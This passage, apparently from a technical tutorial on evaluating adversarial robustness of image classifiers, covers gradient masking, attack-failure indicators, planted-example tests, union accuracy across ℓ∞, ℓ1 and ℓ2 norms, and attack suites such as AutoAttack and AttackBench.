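The undefended ResNet-18, however, scored only 0.06, as low as the worst masked network. A low cosine means that the loss curves sharply near the image, which is common in networks with no defence. The cosine is useful only for comparing a defended network with thoroughly tested networks of similar design. Gomes makes the related point that each architecture needs its own benchmark from a robust model.

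High similarity between the directions of an attack's successive changes does not guarantee that the attack has searched well. On the MNIST network, ℓ2 PGD tends to fade the same strokes step after step, so its successive changes should point in similar directions even though it never explores the background.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues instead look for faults in the attack run itself. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair.

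| Indicator | What sets it off | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty derivative (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
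| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute model but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the substitute |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator computes the first two indicators on a small sample before the main attack, because either of the faults they detect would make the full run pointless. After the run, the evaluator computes the next three, repairs any faults found, and attacks the affected images again. The last indicator is for attacks that still fail when the other indicators have revealed no fault.

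Pintor and colleagues used this procedure to correct the evaluations of seven defences. They also found signs of unreliable robustness claims for six other image classifiers from a widely used benchmark, and applied the indicators to malware and audio models. They warn that a stronger attack may still exist even if none of the six indicators detects a problem, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

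Learned threshold filters probably trigger none of the six indicators. On the MNIST network, the strokes supply a nonzero gradient, so the first indicator is not triggered. The second samples only points within 0.001 of the image, far short of the threshold. PGD soon stops improving, which counts as convergence under the fourth. There is no substitute model to trigger the fifth, and an unlimited attack can probably succeed by erasing the digit, which would leave the sixth untriggered. A network that binarises its input, by contrast, would trigger the first indicator. The indicators are therefore much better at detecting operations with no derivative than steps that a network has learned.

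### Planting examples that the attack must find

All the methods so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test an attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. They build this model from the defence itself, once for each test image:

1. Draw random points close to the image, well inside the budget, and other random points at exactly the distance ε.
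2. Pass all of them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new final layer with two labels, one for the original image and the close points and the other for the distant points. Rescale its weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's.
4. Skip the image if the new layer makes any mistake on these points. Otherwise, each distant point is an adversarial example within the budget.
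5. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The attack should succeed on almost every image. As a control, Zimmermann and colleagues try about as many random points inside the budget as the attack makes queries. If random guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to be informative. The test works for any kind of attack because it uses only the attack's result.

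Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all with ℓ∞ budgets. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test, so it distinguishes adequate attacks from inadequate ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on "Ensemble everything everywhere", the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of images.

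If an evaluation fails the test, its result is discredited, but the defence may still be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but not refuted. Their test also puts the burden of proof on the people who claim robustness, because a critic can now show that the evidence is inadequate without designing a successful attack.

If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the distant points must also evade the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. A sound attack should pass both tests. Defences without a linear final layer need a version of the test adapted to how they choose a label, which may be impossible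 for some, such as classifiers built on generative models.

An attack must pass this test, but passing is not enough, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the natural ones. This is a particular problem for models with steps. On the MNIST network, planted examples drawn at random would rarely cross a threshold in ℓ2, just as random restarts rarely do. PGD could find them and still miss every natural example that depends on a few bright pixels in the background. An evaluator who suspects a step can plant harder examples by drawing distant points that use the whole perturbation budget on a few randomly chosen pixels. If the new final layer still separates the two groups perfectly, the planted examples exist beyond the step, and an attack that cannot find them is unfit to measure robustness in that norm.

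## Testing in several norms and counting the worst case per input

Testing a model in more than one norm is useful because robustness in one norm may not carry over to another, and because a model's gradients can be useful to an attack in the norm it was trained for but masked in other norms. Two networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ attacks show the difference between these two problems.

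Their CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. At an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, it kept 19.4% under their gradient-based attack, SLIDE, and 52.7% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. On their MNIST network, the Pointwise Attack was the stronger of the two, leaving 15.0% accuracy compared with 66.9% under SLIDE. A second norm needs its own gradient-free attack, because an evaluator who added only a gradient-based ℓ1 attack would have found the CIFAR-10 network's weakness but missed most of the MNIST network's.

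### Average accuracy and union accuracy

Average accuracy and union accuracy both combine results from several norms. Let Aᵢ be the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in norm i. Average accuracy is the mean of the Aᵢ. Union accuracy, U, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. The average describes an attacker who picks a norm at random before seeing the image, while the union describes one who picks the best norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union more natural for security and the average clearer for showing trade-offs between robustness in different norms.

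For the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, 911 of 1,000 test images survived the ℓ∞ attacks, 121 the ℓ1 attacks and 113 the ℓ2 attacks. The average accuracy is

(91.1 + 12.1 + 11.3) / 3 = 38.2%.

Only 68 images survived every attack, so the union accuracy is 6.8%. The average accuracy is more than five times as high because the high ℓ∞ result offsets two low ones.

The union has to come from a record of which attack broke which image. The separate accuracies only limit it to a range:

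max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − Aᵢ)) ≤ U ≤ min Aᵢ.

Here the range is 0 to 11.3%. Counting the worst case per image does not correct for weak attacks. With only the PGD and SLIDE results (91.1%, 66.9% and 78.1%), the average would have been 78.7% and the union between 36.1% and 66.9%.

Papers don't always use the word "union" in this sense. *Generalist++* (2025), which trains networks for several norms, defines it as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. By that definition the MNIST network would score 51.2%, although it can correctly classify at most 11.3% of images under attack in both norms. *S2O* (2026), which covers another training method, uses the per-image definition and notes that the union cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. So if the "union" column in a published table is higher than one of the single-norm columns, it doesn't report the per-image union.

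*Auto-ART* reports a third quantity, the lowest of the single-norm accuracies. This is an upper bound on the union accuracy and can be far above it. If half the images fail only in ℓ1 and the other half only in ℓ2, the lowest single-norm accuracy is 50% but the union accuracy is zero.

### When two norms exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness on a simplified task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. They proved that no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, when the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2.

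If d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, then η is 0.03. The sum of the faint features averages 300 for one label and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ∞ changes up to 0.06 | Accuracy under ℓ1 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the faint features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

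The ℓ∞ attack can shift the sum by 600, while the ℓ1 attack can shift it by only 2. But the ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature wherever it matches the label, and the first classifier misclassifies the other 5% of inputs even without an attack.

A cleverer mixture of the features does no better. Suppose a classifier answers +1 with probability p when the strong feature follows the distribution for label +1 and the faint ones that for label −1, and with probability q in the opposite case. The ℓ∞ attack reverses the faint features. An input with label +1 then looks like the first case and one with label −1 like the second, so the accuracy is

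½ · [p + (1 − q)].

An ℓ1 attack that reverses the strong feature in every input swaps the two cases, and the accuracy is

½ · [q + (1 − p)].

The accuracies under these two particular attacks add up to exactly 1. The worst-case accuracies can't be higher, so they add up to at most 1. The union accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier reaches by always giving the same answer.

The result depends on the budgets. With an ℓ1 budget just under 1, no permitted change can flip the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps 95% accuracy in both norms. The proof extends to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, but not to ℓ2, which is paired with itself. On real data, where the theorem need not hold, Tramèr and Boneh measured a far smaller conflict. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained for only one norm kept 71.0% accuracy in ℓ∞ and 66.2%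 in ℓ1. A single network without a trade-off could therefore reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, and their best one reached 61.1%.

### Training against three norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained one network for several norms by attacking every training image once in each norm. Their "max" strategy trains on the resulting image with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The table gives the MNIST results, with budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

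| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

The ℓ2-trained network has higher average accuracy than the ℓ∞-trained one, but all three single-norm networks are close to useless when judged by the union. The two networks trained on all three norms do much better on the union, though a network that matched each single-norm network in its own norm could have reached 71.8%.

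The "max" network's union accuracy of 52.4% is close to its lowest single-norm accuracy of 56.0%. If failures in the three norms were independent, the union accuracy would be only about 25%. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most images are robust either to all three kinds of change or to none, which suggests that some digits are easier to classify robustly.

Part of the shortfall comes from masking that the networks learned in training, along with the threshold filters. In ℓ2, the "max" network, which was trained against three norms, kept 75.7% accuracy under PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. PGD was the stronger attack on the ℓ2-trained network, which kept 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. The "max" network therefore looked slightly better than the ℓ2-trained network under PGD, but its accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower under all ℓ2 attacks together.

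Counting the worst case per image also matters within a single norm. Three ℓ1 attacks on the "avg" network left 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% accuracy, but only 53.9% of images were classified correctly under all three, 8.5 points lower than under the strongest single attack.

Tramèr and Boneh suggest avoiding the masking by training on gradient-free attacks or by extending mathematical proofs of robustness to several norms. Both take a lot of computation. The masking did not appear in their two-norm CIFAR-10 networks, on which SLIDE was far more effective than the Pointwise Attack (the "max" network kept 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack). However, those networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, which suggests that they memorised images instead of finding features that work in both norms.

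### Choosing the norm at every step

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, replaces the three separate training attacks with one, called multi steepest descent:

1. From the current change to the image, compute an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step.
2. Apply each step to its own copy and project each copy back into the budget for its norm.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

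The "max" strategy also keeps the worst of three results, but only after each attack has run separately. Multi steepest descent can begin with an ℓ1 step that brightens a few pixels and continue with an ℓ2 step from the new position. On models whose loss has sharp steps, switching norms this way may move the input to a place where the next step has a gradient to follow.

Maini and colleagues trained networks with all three methods and attacked them with a broad set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, restarting most of them ten times. They used the same MNIST budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, and CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

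| Accuracy | "Max" | "Avg" | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 61.9% | 60.1% | 67.9% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 65.0% |
| MNIST, union | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, union | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Masking again hid the "avg" network's weakness in ℓ1. Its accuracy was 66.5% under PGD but 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The network trained with multi steepest descent had similar accuracy under both attacks, 70.4% and 70.7%. It had also learned fewer threshold filters, which fits the explanation that these filters cause the masking.

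The robustness of the trained networks depends heavily on the training settings. Maini and colleagues trained MNIST networks with many combinations of step sizes and tested each one with three PGD attacks and the Pointwise Attack. With the "max" strategy, only 10% of the combinations gave a union accuracy above 40%, and "avg" was even more sensitive. With multi steepest descent, about 40% of the runs exceeded 50%. Nearly every network exceeded 50% under the PGD attacks alone, so tuning with only gradient-based attacks would have given little reason to prefer one setting over another. Maini and colleagues also had to raise the ℓ1 training budget from 10 to 12 on MNIST and stop the "max" run after four epochs to get good results from the older strategies.

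Weakening the attacks raised the measured accuracy by as much as some improvements in training do. The MNIST network that scored 58.4% scored 65.2% under a smaller set of attacks without restarts, meant to match Tramèr and Boneh's. Maini and colleagues compare the 65.2% with Tramèr and Boneh's 52.4%. But Tramèr and Boneh describe using 40 restarts for their gradient-based attacks, so the comparison probably overstates the newer method's advantage. The comparison within the table above is more reliable because all three networks were tested with the same attacks.

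### Attacking in ℓ1

ℓ1 needs an attack of its own because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only one pixel. That makes PGD slow, and it can waste many steps on the same pixel. SLIDE, short for sparse ℓ1 descent, changes a chosen fraction of the pixels at each step:

1. Compute the gradient, and drop any pixel that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push further out.
2. Keep the pixels with the largest derivatives, for example the top 1%.
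3. Move all of them by the same amount in the direction of their signs, so that the changes add up to the step size.
4. Project the total change back into the ℓ1 budget.

The projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. For example, with a budget of 1, changes of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to 1.4, so the projection subtracts 0.15 from the two larger ones and removes the smallest, leaving 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The projection therefore keeps the attack sparse even after many steps on different pixels.

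Pixel limits matter more in ℓ1, where all pixels share one budget, than in ℓ∞, where each pixel has its own. Suppose the budget is 1 and an attack step would raise a white pixel and a black pixel by 0.6 each. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball first reduces each change to 0.5. Clipping then cancels the change to the white pixel, which cannot get any brighter, and leaves half the budget unused. The nearest change that satisfies both the budget and the pixel limits raises only the black pixel, by the full 0.6. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use such an exact projection in their ℓ1 attack. Maini and colleagues found that PGD can also get stuck repeatedly pushing one pixel past its limit, and they exclude such pixels, as SLIDE does.

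The number of pixel values changed per step also affects training. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained with a fixed fraction resisted that version of the attack without becoming robust in general. They then drew the fraction at random between 0.5% and 20%, which is 15 to 614 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Their ℓ1-trained network kept 66.6% accuracy under SLIDE and 84.7% under the Pointwise Attack, so it shows no sign of masking. Maini and colleagues changed only 5 to 20 values per step, and their ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 69.1% under ℓ1 PGD but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The narrow range is a plausible cause, though their ℓ1 budget was also larger. The network's gradient was masked even in the norm it was trained for, so high accuracy under the training attack does not establish robustness in that norm.

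### Choosing comparable budgets

Budgets in different norms have no common unit, and a union accuracy can change a great deal with any one of them. Geometry at least shows whether a budget adds anything. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ∞ change of at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4. Two sets of budgets that *S2O* uses for CIFAR-10 give quite different tests:

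| ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change it allows | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5 | 12 |

In the first row, every permitted ℓ∞ change also lies inside the ℓ2 budget, so the union covers only two distinct threats. The ℓ∞ attack can still find examples that the ℓ2 attack missed. In the second row, each budget allows some changes that the others forbid. Measuring every adversarial example in all the norms is worthwhile because the permitted sets overlap. An image from an ℓ1 attack may also fall within the ℓ2 budget and count there too.

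*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) adjusts for the difficulty of each attack by dividing a model's accuracy under that attack by the accuracy of a standard network trained against it. In Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST results, the "max" network's accuracies in ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 are 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0%, while the specialists, each trained against one of these attacks, reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8%. The resulting ratios are nearly equal, at 79%, 80% and 78%, so the network's lower ℓ2 accuracy mostly reflects a harder budget. The "avg" network's ratios are 84%, 69% and 81%, which is a real imbalance.

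An evaluator can set budgets by training one specialist model per norm and choosing budgets at which the specialists are about equally accurate under attack. If a specialist has masked gradients, its measured accuracy will be too high, and its norm will look easier than it is.

Plotting accuracy against a range of budgets avoids having to choose just one. Scionis and colleagues drew such curves for 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Union accuracy still needs one budget per norm, so the evaluator should fix those budgets before seeing the results and show the curves alongside the results.

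### Mixing kinds of change

Union accuracy only covers attacks that use one kind of change per image. An attacker could also combine two kinds, using a share β of the budget for one and a share 1 − β of the budget for the other. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack.

For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains nothing. Let M∞ be the most that the full ℓ∞ budget can lower the true label's margin, and M₁ the most that the full ℓ1 budget can. The mixed attack lowers it by at most

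β · M∞ + (1 − β) · M₁,

which is a weighted average and never exceeds the larger of the two. A neural network that is nearly linear around each image should behave similarly. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the mixed attack reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Rotations and shifts are different because their effect isn't proportional to their size. Suppose the largest allowed rotation lowers the margin by 6 and half that rotation lowers it by 5, while the largest allowed ℓ∞ noise lowers it by 6 and half that noise lowers it by 3. Combining the two halves then lowers the margin by 8, more than either perturbation alone at full size. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the combination is stronger for certain linear classifiers on a variant of their artificial task.

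To test it, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, added ℓ∞ noise with the remaining share of the budget, and kept the worst result.

| Network, trained with the "max" strategy | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

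On MNIST, one image in five was classified correctly under each kind of change alone but misclassified under a mixture of them. Since the attack only sampled the possible rotations, the true accuracy could be lower. Union accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who picks one kind of change from a list, and gives little information about robustness to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh did not run the mixed attack on the MNIST networks trained for three norms, because masked gradients would have made the results unreliable.

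### Results from 2023 to 2026

MultiRobustBench tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They include attacks in the three norms, colour shifts, small distortions that move pixels, and changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. Each score is the ratio to a specialist described above, as a percentage. The best average over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score was 3.30, so every model had at least one attack under which it kept no more than 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy, which is worse than the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

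The number of norms a model was trained against did not determine its rank. The model with the best average was trained on all three, but the runner-up, at 65.44, was trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million extra synthetic images. Distortions that move pixels were the hardest attacks overall, and none of the 16 models was trained on them.

Dai and colleagues used two gradient-based attacks for the three norms and accepted only deterministic models with nonzero gradients. A network with learned threshold filters would meet those conditions and could still mask its gradients, so a good score in ℓ1 or ℓ2 is weaker evidence of robustness than a bad score is of vulnerability.

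More recent tests confirm that a model's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is a poor guide to its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Scionis and colleagues, at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Each is the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from their own set of attacks.

| Network trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
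| ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 35.5% |
| All three, by Maini and colleagues | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The last row is well below the 47.0% union accuracy that Maini and colleagues reported in 2020. The ℓ∞ budget is slightly larger here (0.031 instead of 0.03), but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets are the same, and accuracy is still 13 points lower in ℓ1 and 5 points lower in ℓ2. Some of this may come from a different copy of the model or different test images. Stronger attacks are the likelier cause in ℓ1, where methods have improved most. The ℓ2-trained network has the highest limit on its union accuracy, although it was trained on only one norm. This shows that a label such as "trained for three norms" can't replace testing, but it doesn't show that ℓ2 training is better, because the networks differ in more than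 the norm.

Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks, and they state that their attack set doesn't fairly evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. *Auto-ART* has the same limitation in ℓ1 and ℓ2. It reports that ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models lost 23.5 points on average in their worst norm. The ℓ∞-trained network in the table lost 57 points, so that average may well understate the loss. The abstract also describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the paper's results give that gap as 11.2 points.

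The newest training results are still modest. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a network in which some layers have several alternative versions, or experts, and small routers choose one expert in each of those layers for each image. The network's union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for multi steepest descent.

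When a router picks a single expert, its output can change abruptly, and an attacker can exploit this. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the expert specialised in ℓ1 and makes that expert fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, both below the reported union accuracy. If the attack used the paper's standard ℓ∞ budget, the reported union figures are too high. The effect was much larger when the ImageNet-100 network was allowed more specialised experts. Its ℓ∞ accuracy rose to 47.5% under AutoAttack but fell to 15.7% under the attack on the router, so the usual tests would have made the weaker design look better.

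### When one norm is enough

A claim that is only about ℓ∞ robustness doesn't need tests in ℓ1 and ℓ2. An image with four white pixels added doesn't refute the claim that a network keeps 88% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and the network's ℓ∞ robustness isn't false just because its ℓ2 robustness is. Robustness in one norm can also be useful on its own if the application limits an attacker to that kind of change.

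A claim of robustness in one norm still needs testing with several kinds of attack in that norm, as the ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network shows. The claim also covers small changes measured in other norms. A change with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.3 cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so an adversarial example of that length counts against a claim of ℓ∞ robustness at 0.3, whichever attack found it.

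The objection fails when a paper makes a broader claim. A paper that calls a model "robust" without naming a norm, recommends it for use against real attackers, or ranks it above a model trained for another norm is making a claim about input changes it has not tested. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first in ℓ∞ over all budgets ranked 13th of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Tests in ℓ∞ alone would support its first place in that norm, but not a claim that it is the most robust of the 20.

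## Putting the suite together and stating what it supports

AutoAttack is the usual starting point for testing an image classifier. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each model. Only one of the four works without gradients, so a model whose loss has steps needs further tests.

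### What AutoAttack's four members add

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which overconfident scores don't weaken, makes nine such runs, each towards one of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which minimises the size of the change, also aims at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack makes one run of 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

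An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the other model, it was 0.03 points higher.

The table gives accuracies for five of these networks, including one defence by Pang and colleagues and one by Chan and colleagues. All the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, with a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

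| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
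| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one network. FAB, for example, didn't break any images on the k-winners-take-all network. The DLR version of Auto-PGD is the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any of the 49 models. Square Attack is the weakest of the four on the first and third networks but the strongest on the two whose loss has steps.

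AutoAttack can also miss many adversarial examples. It left that network with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left a similar network with 0.16%. When every layer has jumps, a single run of one gradient-free attack is not enough to establish robustness.

### A smooth front end that AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack can fail even on a model with no visible obstacle to the gradient. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is fully differentiable, and a shortcut carries the image past its layers, which normally helps gradients flow. They trained only the front end, on PGD examples, with a very small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

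The front end barely changed the images, but it masked the gradient almost completely. An ordinary ResNet-18 behind it had 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1%, so the standard version of AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, would have exposed this model.

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, which runs only Auto-PGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. Because this version has no gradient-free attack, they added Square Attack. The table shows results for attacks at 8/255 on models whose classifiers had some adversarial training at 2/255.

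| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Auto-PGD on the classifiers alone, then transferred | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The last attack relies on the front end returning nearly the same image it receives. An attacker can therefore ignore the front end, compute adversarial examples on the classifier behind it, and pass them to the complete model. With 500 test images, the 99% margins for the ensemble are ±2.5 points for the 90.8% figure and ±3.6 points for the 18.2% figure, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

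Two effects protect the ensemble from AutoAttack. Ordinary ResNet-18 ensembles without front ends kept 2% accuracy under PGD and 76% under Square Attack. With front ends, they kept 89% and 74%. The random choice of model therefore hinders Square Attack, and the front end hinders PGD, which relies on the gradient. An evaluator can undo the effect of the random choice by attacking each member of the ensemble separately, or by averaging the scores over several queries before each decision, as Croce and Hein did when they tested randomised models.

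Even an evaluator who did not know about the bypass would have had a warning, because the results failed one of the consistency checks. Accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image.

### A protocol for a model suspected of steps

The following order runs the cheap attacks first, so that the expensive ones have fewer images left to attack.

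1. Write down the norms, budgets, test images and total number of queries before the first attack.
2. Look for steps in the code, the first layer and the gradients, and plant adversarial examples to check that each attack can find them.
3. Run AutoAttack in every norm that it supports.
4. Replace the derivative of each suspected step and attack again, with several surrogates. Test every result on the original model.
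5. Run a score-based attack that makes changes large enough to cross the step.
6. Run a decision-based attack from several misclassified images.
7. Write an attack for this particular defence. It may remove a component, attack an earlier layer, or start a gradient-based search from an example that the decision-based attack found.
8. Measure each successful example in all the norms, and count it in every norm whose budget it respects.
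9. Save the examples and check them on the original model with a separate program. For a randomised model, use fresh random draws.
10. Count an image as surviving only if no attack broke it.

Steps 4 to 6 need different attacks in different norms:

| Norm | Surrogate gradient | Score-based | Decision-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with replaced derivatives | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
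| ℓ2 | The same, plus a version that changes only a few pixels per step | Square Attack | Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump |
| ℓ1 | SLIDE with replaced derivatives | Differences measured one pixel at a time, followed by sparse steps | Pointwise Attack |

Kai Wang uses the lowest accuracy under any single attack instead of the tenth rule. That would have given 20.4% rather than 18.5% on the k-winners-take-all network.

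Removing broken images saves queries, but it makes the attacks hard to compare. The last attack runs only on images that all the others failed to break, so its success rate is a poor measure of its strength. The evaluator should choose a random comparison set of about 100 images and run every attack on all of them. The consistency checks then use this set.

It is also best to decide in advance when to stop. A reasonable rule for a single attack is to keep doubling its queries until a doubling breaks fewer than 1% of the remaining images, then try one more starting point, width or surrogate. The whole suite can stop when two consecutive attacks of different kinds each break fewer than 0.5% of the test images. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a suite that meets them may still have missed something. Someone who only wants to refute a published claim can stop as soon as accuracy is clearly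 below the claimed figure.

### Choosing implementations and automated tools

The same attack can be strong in one software library and nearly useless in another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe AttackBench, which compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks with equal numbers of queries. It scores each attack by its "optimality". Plot a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget under one attack, and call the area under this curve A. Plot it again using the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and call that area B. If R is the area there would be if accuracy never fell over the same range of budgets, then

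optimality = (R − A) / (R − B).

With R = 1.8, A = 0.9 and B = 0.8, an attack scores 90%. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The original *AttackBench* paper (2024) also reports five programming errors in attack code. Running the chosen implementation on a public model with a known result is therefore worthwhile before a long evaluation.

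Scionis and colleagues used the same score to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. Their method starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack gains the most optimality per query. Some attacks end up with thousands of queries, including restarts, and others with only 100. They chose the division on 17 defences and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the resulting suites matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 defences in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

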